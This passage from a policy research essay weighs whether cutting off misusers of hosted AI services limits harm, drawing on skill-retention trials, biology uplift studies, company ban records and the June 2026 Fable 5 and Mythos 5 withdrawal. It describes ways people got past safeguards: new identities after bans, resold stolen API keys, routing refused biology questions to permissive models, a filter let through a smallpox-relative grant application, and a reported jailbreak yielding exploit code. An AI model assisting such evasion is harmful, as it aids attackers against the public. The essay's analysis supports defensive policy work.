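Programmers show the same split. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 experienced Python users two short tasks with a code library none of them had used. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the assisted half scored about four points lower, a difference the researchers put at 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run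 into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, because some people spent many minutes writing questions to it.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the assisted programmers by how they had worked. Four people handed the whole job to the AI, finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%. Two had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a map of research in this area, classes the way participants used the AI as observed rather than assigned. The pattern still matters because the two people who averaged 86% had the same product as the four who averaged 39%, and the two groups looked much the same in the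 first part of each session.

The same assistant taught one user and did the work for another, so it is hard to sort AI help into advice and action by looking at the product.

Shen and Tamkin also expect the loss to be larger with agents, because a person who delegates a task to an agent does not even have to think about what to ask. They did not test this. If they are right, the most capable kind of hosted service also leaves its users with the least skill.

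In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested 124 people on logic puzzles before and after some of them had access to AI help. Each puzzle involved putting six objects in order from a set of clues. For twenty minutes in the middle of the session, some people could give up a small part of their score to have a simulated AI reveal the place of one object. The researchers randomly assigned people to no AI, AI with a smaller score deduction or AI with a larger one. Using the AI was optional, and 33 of the 82 people who had access never used it.

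People who asked for help later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute without it, against 3.86 for people who had not asked, but this may be because people who find the puzzles hard ask for more help. The randomised comparison is more trustworthy, but its evidence for a difference is weaker. All the groups got faster between the first phase and the last. The group without AI gained 1.95 objects per minute, the group with expensive AI 1.66 and the group with cheap AI 1.32. The difference between the no-AI and cheap-AI groups passes only a lenient test, one-sided at the 10% level, and at the end the groups differed in speed but not in accuracy.

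Taken at face value, the results show that people with cheap help still learned about two thirds as much as people with none. In the harm model, the service becomes the more dangerous help once a banned user keeps about that same share of what a learner would know. The match is a coincidence, since the model's numbers are invented, but it shows that what people keep after losing a service need not be negligible. These people made fewer than seven requests on average and did most of the reasoning themselves, so someone who watches an agent do a whole job would probably keep less.

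### When some of the help stays

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result for learning in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply with a diagnosis and a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone worked without the assistant to explain the root cause of the problem and answer questions about the material.

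People with less education scored 1.242 standard deviations higher with the assistant than similar people without it, and they were still 0.171 standard deviations ahead in the follow-up. More educated people scored 0.834 standard deviations higher with the assistant, but their lead in the follow-up was too small to distinguish from zero.

If a standard deviation means roughly the same on both tests, the less educated users kept about 14% of what the assistant had given them. That is well below the 29% at which advice stops being worth permitting in the two-period example. Even 14% may overstate what they learned, because the follow-up covered the same problem they had just worked on. Someone who remembers why one imaginary company lost money may not be better at diagnosing the next one. Cruces and colleagues describe the follow-up as a check on where the gains came from, not as a general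 test of skill.

Effort seems to explain much of the difference between people. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they worked hard, but only those who combined heavy use with sustained effort did much better in the follow-up. They also had a reason to try, because they could earn about $18 in gift cards by performing well. In contrast, Liu and colleagues told their participants that wrong answers would have no penalty, and Shen and Tamkin told theirs to finish as fast as they could. Someone who badly wants to learn how to break into a bank is in a different situation from the participants given either instruction.

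The results also depend on what the AI users are compared with. In most of these trials the control group practised the same task without AI, which is a demanding standard because people learn by practising. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people that used an easier standard, people who got ChatGPT's hints on mathematics problems improved by 17%, while people who got no help improved by 1.85%.

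Trattner (2026) explains the difference with a made-up case in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for testing what people retain from AI fact-checking tools. Suppose people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after no practice. The AI looks useless compared with practising alone and valuable compared with no practice, and both comparisons are correct.

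The right comparison group for misuse depends on the person. A determined attacker who would have studied anyway should be compared with the people who practise alone, and an AI that supplies answers may even slow that attacker's learning. Someone who would never have opened a textbook should be compared with people who do not practise at all. Whatever that person remembers from an AI session is new to them, so there may be a real gain even where trials found a "loss". Shen and Tamkin's assisted programmers still averaged about half marks on a library they had never used before that hour, although some of that score must reflect what they already knew about Python.

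### Trials in dangerous biology

The largest trial in a field with catastrophic potential took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 people with almost no laboratory experience through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together stand in for building a virus. They received no training except in safety rules. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

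Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and with so few successes the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. On one of the basic tasks, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For those models and users, a modest benefit is likely and a very large one is unlikely.

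Participants who used the AI more did not do better. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration is better than text at conveying tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions leave out. Participants who had the AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

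The gains were much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The study was small, with ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with technical backgrounds, but some worked for up to 13 hours on a single task. AI gave no measurable advantage on one long exercise for which everyone had received the key scientific paper, so it may have helped mainly by finding the right source.

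The models working alone often beat the novices who used them. This suggests that the novices were relying on the AI's ability, and using it imperfectly, more than developing their own. The novices' written answers also suggest this. They were longer than the answers of people without AI and more often written as step-by-step lists, and the researchers conclude that many contained text from the models.

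The ten non-technical participants alternated between working with and without AI from one task to the next over two months, so the people who answered without AI had been using it on other questions. Yet on a hard virology test, they averaged 5% without AI and 28% with it. If the sessions with AI had taught them much virology, some of it should have shown up in the sessions without AI. This is at most a hint that they learned little, because there were only ten people and the questions were different each time.

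Both the laboratory trial and the computer-based one used models that are now more than a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, cites evidence that current models can guide a user accurately through a demanding virology procedure. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Neither trial tested such people as a separate group.

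*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial with a newer model. Novices had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous virology project using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, and no other resources. They had no laboratory, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but it also reports that the sample was small, an outlier affected the result, and the result was not statistically significant. Because the trial compared only two AI models, it also can't show how much either one helps beyond an internet search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, which should provide stronger evidence.

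In all of these studies, people using AI still had it when their performance was measured. Hong and colleagues collected their last data on the final day of the eight weeks, while the AI group still had access. The trial therefore measures what a novice can do with AI, but doesn't show what that novice could still do after being banned from the service.

How much people can still do without the AI may depend heavily on the kind of work. An AI can write a whole computer program for someone who never reads it, but it could not handle the laboratory equipment for these novices. Those who succeeded at a task had done it themselves, usually after several attempts, and losing access to the AI would not undo that practice. So laboratory help could have a low immediate effect and a high $r$, while help with computer tasks has a high immediate effect and a low $r$. This is an inference from how the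 trials worked, and neither tested it.

### Weeks and months later

Nearly all the tests of unaided performance took place within minutes of the last use of AI. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the loss they found lasts for hours or days. A short-lived dip, caused for example by irritation at losing the tool, would produce the same results as a lasting failure to learn.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) is a partial exception. In this study, 55 programming students were tested on the content of their own work straight after they submitted it and again 48 hours later. Students who had used AI recalled 41% at first, against 53% for those who had not, and the gap was the same at the second test. Only 48% of the AI users could accurately recall a single line of the code they had just handed in, compared with 85% of the others. Both groups forgot at the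 same rate, so the AI seems to have reduced how much students learned without weakening their memory of what they did learn.

A follow-up after two days can't show what people will retain after a year. There is slight evidence that physical skills last somewhat longer. *CANINE* (2026) tested a coaching system that teaches visually impaired people to walk with a robot guide dog. Two weeks after training, the simpler skills had held steady and the harder ones had improved. Only five people came back for that test, and the paper reports the result as preliminary.

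A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lose more of a skill the longer they go without using it. Trattner cites work on airline pilots in automated cockpits, which found that the skills they rarely practised had declined, especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures. These findings should be somewhat reassuring where causing harm depends on remembering a long procedure.

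Forgetting protects against misuse less than it seems to, because skills fade through disuse and someone who commits fraud every week stays in practice. The harm model used the same decay rate for all knowledge, 20% a year, but the rate is probably close to zero for active offenders and higher for people who learned something dangerous and never used it. These people were doing little harm anyway. Forgetting helps most against someone who learns now and plans to act once, much later, but even that person can go back to their notes.

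Longer exposure to AI might also wear down existing skills. Trattner summarises two studies of this, one of which followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. It estimated that those who took up AI got higher marks for homework and lower marks in closed-book exams. The other found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 22.4% of colonoscopies after their clinics had introduced AI, down from 28.4% before. Neither study assigned AI use at random, so other changes may explain the results. If the effect is real, a criminal who relies on an AI service for a year could be less able when cut off than when they signed up. Trattner also cites a decision-making experiment in which people neither lost nor gained skill after the AI was gone, so the decline does not always occur.

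### How much of the advice a ban takes back

Judging by the trials, $r$ is somewhere between zero and perhaps 15% for an ordinary user in a hurry. It was sometimes negative when measured against people who practised alone. This weakens the claim that advice is irreversible. When a chatbot feeds someone answers for an afternoon, the ability they gain mostly lasts only while they have access, which the provider can cut off. Much of the formal argument in favour of hosted agents therefore applies to hosted chatbots too.

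But the $r$ in the formula should be an average weighted by harm, because the people who do the most harm may also be the ones who learn the most. Suppose that nine users in ten keep nothing and the tenth keeps everything. The plain average is 10%, which looks safe. If the tenth user is also five times as harmful as each of the others, the weighted average is $5/14$, or about 36%, and the advice is no longer worth permitting under the earlier numbers.

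Asking why each step works, trying it and fixing one's own errors was associated with good results in almost every trial. A person who does this is also showing the persistence that a serious attack requires. A tutor designed to teach would help that person more than a chatbot designed to satisfy them quickly. Providers therefore face a tradeoff, because the changes that make AI better for students, such as giving hints instead of answers, also make its help harder to take back from everyone else, including misusers.

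Saved material raises $r$ even when people learn nothing. The trials tested only what people knew, but a consultant who could not answer a question about filtering data could still rerun a program saved last week.

Stronger models probably widen the difference between what people can do with AI and what they can do alone, because they raise performance with the tool and leave the user less to work out. That would lower the share $r$ that people retain, while the absolute amount they retain stays the same or even grows. A low $r$ should therefore not reassure anyone if it is a share of a very large ability. Fifteen percent of an expert's ability may be dangerous in a field where a few pointers are enough, though it may be harmless where partial knowledge achieves nothing.

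### The trial that would settle it

A better experiment could take most of its design from Trattner's proposal. Researchers would randomly assign people to practise with AI, practise without it or do something unrelated for the same length of time. They would then test everyone on new problems, without AI, after perhaps 7 to 14 days. They would also give an earlier test in which a random half of the AI users keep the tool, to measure how much it helps while they have it. Trattner warns that a one-week delay cannot show what lasts for months, and that the first test is itself practice, which could distort the results of the second.

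To answer the question about misuse, the trial would also have to compare an AI that teaches with an AI that does the work, and to separate what participants remember from what they saved in files. The tasks could be harmless stand-ins, such as security exercises on practice computers or laboratory work with safe materials.

| Practice over several weeks | Delayed test on new tasks |
|---|---|
| A tutor explains and the participant does the work | No AI, no saved material |
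| A tutor explains and the participant does the work | No AI, own notes and files |
| An agent does the work at the participant's request | No AI, no saved material |
| An agent does the work at the participant's request | No AI, own notes and files |
| Tutor or agent, as before | AI still available |
| Web and books only | No AI, own notes and files |
| Unrelated activity | No AI |

Comparing people who still have the AI with people who have lost it but kept their files measures what a ban takes away. Comparing the second group with people who never practised measures what a banned user keeps. If people keep almost nothing from using agents but a great deal from using tutors, the case for permitting the service and withholding the knowledge becomes much stronger. If they keep about the same from both once they have their files, most of that case disappears.

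Some participants should hear at the start that they will lose the AI and that their pay depends on the final test. Liu and colleagues removed it without warning, which suits a study of schoolwork. But someone who plans a crime through a commercial service knows that the company may close the account, and so has good reason to learn or save what they can while they have access. The most useful result may be the gap between warned and unwarned participants, which would measure how far a motivated learner can raise $r$ on purpose.

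The tasks would have to be hard enough to matter but easy enough for people to finish. Only nine of the 153 people in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial completed the full sequence, so retesting them would have shown almost nothing. About 95 of the 153 succeeded at the easier task on which the AI seemed to help. Retesting those people in the laboratory two weeks later, without the AI, would have been a modest addition to an eight-week trial.

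## Records of account bans: how long access lasts and who returns

In the harm model, the danger of a hosted service depends largely on how long misusers keep access and how often they return after a ban. AI companies have begun to publish records of the accounts they close, which give a rough idea of both. Some capable attackers had access for three or four weeks, and a single break-in could take only a few hours. At least one operator returned within days of a ban.

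### How a ban works

A ban often begins when software flags an account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that check users' messages and behaviour for possible violations. Users can also report abuse, and outside investigators and rival AI companies sometimes pass on tips.

Trained reviewers then look at the flagged conversation in context, because an automated flag may miss the user's intent. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and watch for new ones. The user can appeal.

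"Immediately" here means as soon as the reviewers have decided, and the misuse may have begun long before. OpenAI points out that some risks appear only as a pattern across several conversations that each look harmless, so even an excellent system would take a while to catch a careful user.

In serious cases, Anthropic's investigators also try to trace the accounts to the organisation behind them. They ban the whole group and build detectors based on how it behaved, hoping to recognise it if it returns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which used its Claude models.

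### Eleven million closed accounts

Anthropic also publishes its total number of bans. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025, 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and, in its latest count, 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
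|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, but Anthropic did not necessarily prevent eight times as much harm, because the totals combine very different violations. Anthropic's first two reports described bans as enforcement of its usage policy. The later reports also mention its terms of service and its rules about which countries may use Claude, so the same total may include someone who stole data and someone who only logged in from an unsupported country.

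The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of how many actors were banned. When Alibaba set out to copy Claude's abilities, it used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and quickly moved to a second pool after Anthropic banned the first. If every banned actor had 5,000 accounts, 11.4 million bans would represent fewer than 2,300 actors. By contrast, a consultant with a single subscription used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Closing that account added only one to the total, though it may have mattered more than closing thousands of others.

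OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. The headline numbers on its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 cover child-safety reports and government requests for data, but not the total number of banned accounts. OpenAI also publishes counts of enforcement actions in the European Union, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these counts class warnings as suspensions and that one piece of content can lead to several actions.

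In its threat reports, OpenAI counts networks rather than accounts. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). This measure suits the harm model better, because a network is roughly one actor, however many accounts it has. But the count leaves out the ordinary offenders whom OpenAI bans without writing a report.

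### What happened before the cut-off

Anthropic's cases show more about timing than its totals do.

| Case | Time with access | Harm before the cut-off | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group | About three weeks on one stolen key | Broke into a French retail chain and continued attacks on a nonprofit | Anthropic banned linked accounts and contacted victims |
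| Individual break-ins | Two to three hours each | Took control of one company's cloud systems and copied data in bulk from another | A ban could not recover the data |
| Lone hacktivist | A month, entirely on stolen keys | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and copied 12 to 26 gigabytes of data | Anthropic disrupted the campaign, but the attacker had already published a searchable database of people |
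| Extortionist who turned to AI companies | About four days for one wave of attacks | Attacked roughly 30 companies | The attacker never reached the unreleased Claude model they wanted |
| Life-sciences platform | Not reported | Gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve | Anthropic banned it in May 2026, and the operator was back within days |
| Bird-flu researcher | Several weeks | Got mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis | Anthropic banned the account |
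| Dating-app studio | At least two weeks | Used AI personas that posed as people to at least 25,000 users | Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and alerted other AI companies |
| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Not reported | Built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The ban stopped further design work but not the finished system |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Not reported | Developed guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success | Anthropic banned them, but they had simulation tools that work without Claude |

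The times are rough because Anthropic usually gives the length of a campaign, or of the part it examined, rather than the time between the first forbidden request and the ban. It gives neither for the Malian and Yemeni projects. The table suggests that timing mattered less in those cases, because each user needed Claude to design something and could run the result without it.

The delay mattered greatly in the cyberattacks. The wave against AI companies hit seven or eight new targets a day, so cutting the attacker off on the first day instead of the fourth would have spared more than 20 companies an attempted break-in, though it would not have helped the first few. The thieves with the stolen key had three weeks, enough time for about 168 three-hour break-ins even at one at a time.

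These attackers also seem to have depended heavily on the service. Anthropic found that many of them did not understand the systems they were robbing and left the details to the AI. This is consistent with the experiments in which people retained little after an AI did their work. A ban should therefore have removed most of their ability, at least until they got another account.

Anthropic describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes". Autonomy increases the speed and scale of attacks, while their severity depends on many other things. Some of these operations ran for hours or days with little supervision, but in several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. A provider that blocked long unsupervised runs but still let users direct an agent one command at a time would probably have slowed the mass campaigns but missed several of the worst cases.

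The success of people who directed every step complicates the proposal to permit knowledge and withhold autonomous services, because it suggests that the boundary between safe and dangerous services is not at full autonomy. It does not show that advice alone would have been enough, since these people still used Claude to run commands and sort through stolen data.

### Stolen keys

The hacktivist and the data thieves both used other people's API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so the provider knows which customer to bill. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's own systems.

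An attacker with a stolen key gets computing power at someone else's expense, and the provider sees the activity under a legitimate customer's name. Misuse probably takes longer to find as a result, because the provider has to separate the attacker's requests from the owner's. Cancelling the key also interrupts the owner's business.

Stolen keys also give banned users a way to return without signing up again, which is when a provider would normally try to recognise them and keep them out. Anthropic describes a criminal market in which brokers resell stolen keys, so the obstacle to returning may be the price of another key. In the harm model, this raises the chance of re-entry $p$ even if the provider can recognise everyone it has banned.

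### Who comes back

The clearest case of users returning after a ban involves a life-sciences platform. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to study mutations that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to the platform, which served dozens of researchers, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them.

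The operator regained access within days and was developing the platform again within weeks, under new identities. The researchers could still reach Claude, which helped edit papers on the chikungunya work. The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

It is not clear how much harm this did. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). But the ban kept this determined group out for only days, even though Anthropic had investigated the group closely, had help from outside and banned every account it could connect to it.

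OpenAI has also seen banned users return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) devotes a chapter to "recidivist" activity by an influence operation called STORM-2035, and the October edition describes the return of a probably Russian group. Banned users may also turn up at a different company. Anthropic found a Kenyan operation mass-producing political posts after OpenAI warned it about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that some groups use several companies' models at different stages of the same project. These groups already have access elsewhere when one company bans them.

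A provider may not notice when a banned user returns. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, according to the broadcaster CP24 (2026). O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, wrote to the Canadian government that the attacker had used a second account despite a system for detecting repeat violators. OpenAI discovered that account only after the attacker's name became public. This is evidence that the company could fail to recognise someone it had already judged dangerous enough to ban. O'Leary does not describe what the attacker did with the second account, so the letter is not evidence that ChatGPT helped with the killings.

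Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Still, Anthropic concludes that such institutions routinely get around its access controls, which resemble a ban imposed in advance.

### Where cutting people off seems to have worked

The record is most encouraging for influence operations. Propagandists often use an AI model to plan a campaign and write its material, so the AI company may see the campaign before the public does. Anthropic describes nine operations and reports that most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement. Anthropic stopped several of them before they could build an audience. It also caught a commercial surveillance project at the pilot stage, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets.

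OpenAI reports similar cases. Posts by two banned groups mostly attracted little or no response (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026), and a Russian campaign built around a fake think tank also seems to have reached fairly small audiences (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

But it is hard to know how much of this is due to the bans. One operation that Anthropic says it disrupted "early" had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. The sites showed signs of coordination in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network probably had almost three more months to find readers. It may have failed because nobody wanted to read its articles. Operations with an established outlet did better. One Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to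 prepare material for daily broadcasts on a local radio station.

A ban can also leave an operation's reach intact. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated another Russian operation, which ran a front organisation in Latin America, five on a six-level scale of reach. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, so losing it would have slowed their paperwork without taking away their audience.

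Restrictions that apply before any ban have a better record in the most dangerous fields. The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but filters on the stronger models pushed the work onto Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these gave much less help than its best models would have. The researcher kept access for weeks, but the delay did less damage because the models were weaker.

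Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have its strongest safeguards against hacking. This is good news but not conclusive. The Mythos models are not open to the general public, so fewer criminals could have tried them, and Anthropic may have missed some activity.

The filters also have gaps. In about an hour, one user had the newer Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application for research on relatives of smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Banning the user even a day later would have been too late to withhold the document.

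### What the companies cannot see

All these records leave out people who were never caught. If a provider detects clumsy attackers after a month and never detects skilled ones, average access in its published cases will be a month, but the true average will be much longer. Returns are also undercounted, because a company can count a banned user's return only if it recognises them.

The published cases are also biased in the other direction, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel ones and states that they "aren't typical misuse". Someone who made one clumsy request, lost their account the same day and gave up would not appear among them. The cases therefore probably understate how well bans work against casual misusers and overstate how well they work against the most skilled.

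Outside tips give a small indication of what companies miss. Two of Anthropic's nine influence cases began with a tip: the Kenyan case with one from OpenAI, and the Central African case with one from investigators who track Russia's Wagner Group. Anthropic's own systems had apparently not led it to either operation. The share of operations that escape detection can't be estimated from these cases, because nobody knows how many both Anthropic and its informants missed. In the earlier two-period example, the service was worth permitting only if the provider noticed more than about 71% of harmful use, and these records cannot show whether any company notices that much.

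How often banned users return is just as uncertain. Anthropic's half-yearly figures do not include the number who came back, and even if they did, a percentage could mislead. Suppose that 90 out of 100 banned users never return, while the other ten keep returning until each has had ten periods of access. Only 10% of the users return, but they account for 100 of the 190 periods. A provider that assumed every user had a 10% chance of returning after each ban would expect only about 111 periods in total.

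### What these times imply for revocation

The observed times before a ban are close to the harm model's invented figure of one month. With that figure, the service became as harmful as the knowledge when two thirds of banned users returned. If the ban comes after three weeks, as with the stolen key, the threshold rises to about 77%. Most casual misusers probably return at a lower rate than that, but the cases suggest that organised groups return at a much higher one.

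When someone always returns, it is more useful to ask what share of the time they have access. If each period of access lasts $L$ days and each gap lasts $G$ days, the share is

$$\frac{L}{L+G}$$

Someone who keeps each account for three weeks and needs three days to replace it has access 87.5% of the time, so the bans reduce their use by only an eighth. If the provider caught each new account within three days, access would fall to half the time. It would also fall to half if replacing an account took three weeks. With both changes, the user would have access only an eighth of the time.

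A company can therefore do much to hinder slow projects by revoking access, even if it never keeps anyone out permanently, provided that it detects misusers quickly and makes each return difficult. Stolen keys make both harder to do. None of this helps much against a three-hour break-in, which is nearly always over before the company bans the account.

### The cost of wrongful bans

The obvious way to cut off misusers sooner is to act on weaker evidence, but that means closing more innocent people's accounts. Anthropic's figures may already reflect this. Bans rose nearly eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The company may also have become more generous with appeals, so the increase is only suggestive.

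The 42,000 overturned bans probably understate the number of mistakes, because most banned users never appealed. If the bans that were not appealed had been wrong as often as appeals succeeded, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. That figure is probably far too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal.

Some mistaken bans affect the people a provider would most want to help. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works), then apologised and restored the account after 11 days. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unverified complaint on an internet forum, an agricultural business says its whole organisation lost its Claude accounts. The writer wondered whether conversations about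 fertiliser were the cause.

The two-period example gives a rough idea of how many wrongful bans are worth accepting. If each user brings a benefit of 1 and each dangerous user causes a harm of 15, banning a suspicious group is worthwhile when more than one member in 15 is dangerous. The provider should then be willing to ban up to 14 innocent people to stop one attacker. For spam, where the harm may be only twice the benefit, it should ban no more than one innocent person for each spammer.

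Those sums count the whole benefit as lost when someone is wrongly banned. Many of these people could use another company's model, which would make mistakes less harmful and aggressive enforcement easier to justify. But the attacker can often switch too, in which case the ban also prevents less harm.

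## Natural experiments: whole services switched off and attack code that leaked

A banned user can come back with a new account or a stolen key, but neither works once the provider has switched the service off for everybody. Such shutdowns are rare but informative. Most of the people who lose access did nothing to cause it, so a change in their behaviour afterwards is more likely to be an effect of the loss. Researchers call such events natural experiments.

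### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, who used it to defend software. By the end of that Friday, no customer could use either model.

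Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards and reported it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. After the US government learned of the report, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the two models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented.

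Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the directive took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn's article about the shutdown is timestamped 12:25 that night, so the withdrawal took at most about seven hours.

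Restoring access took much longer. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable's users regained access the next day, nearly 19 days after losing it. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

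So a company can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening. The pause also gave Anthropic time to train a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic then released the model again.

However, the withdrawal was indiscriminate. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, almost all of whom presumably had nothing to do with breaking into computers. The earlier calculation for wrongful bans applies here too. If one user in 10,000 is dangerous, cutting everyone off is worthwhile only if the harm each dangerous user would do is at least 10,000 times the benefit an ordinary user gets. An attack on a power grid could do that much harm, but routine fraud probably would not.

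Anthropic also did not want to shut Fable down, and evidently would not have done so without the order. The company called the order a misunderstanding, complained that the letter lacked details of the security concern, and argued that one narrow trick did not justify recalling a commercial product. This fits the earlier worry that providers will hesitate to take a profitable capability away from every customer. A government can overcome that hesitation, but it may also act on weak evidence.

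How much the shutdown protected anyone depends on what else was available. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration attack, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, anyone who wanted that help could still get it throughout the 19 days, because all the other Claude models stayed on.

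The tests covered only what was in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, no other model could match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the order deprived its users of a capability they could not replace. Those users were the vetted defenders, the people least likely to misuse it. The general public lost a model that had close substitutes for the reported misuse.

Neither of Anthropic's two statements includes figures on where users went or whether misuse fell. A fall in misuse would have been hard to measure, because the models had been out for only three days, barely long enough for a criminal to build anything around them, and Anthropic's later review of misuse found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. A researcher with access to the companies' records could run a better test by checking whether suspicious requests to Opus 4.8 and to rival models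 rose during those weeks.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

An older and milder shutdown gives better evidence about users. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Two economists at Monash University used the block to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, with a public, time-stamped record of their work.

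Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. They could not simply compare Italians before and after the ban, because Easter was approaching and output might have changed anyway. Instead, they took the change in Italy and subtracted the change in the neighbouring countries over the same days:

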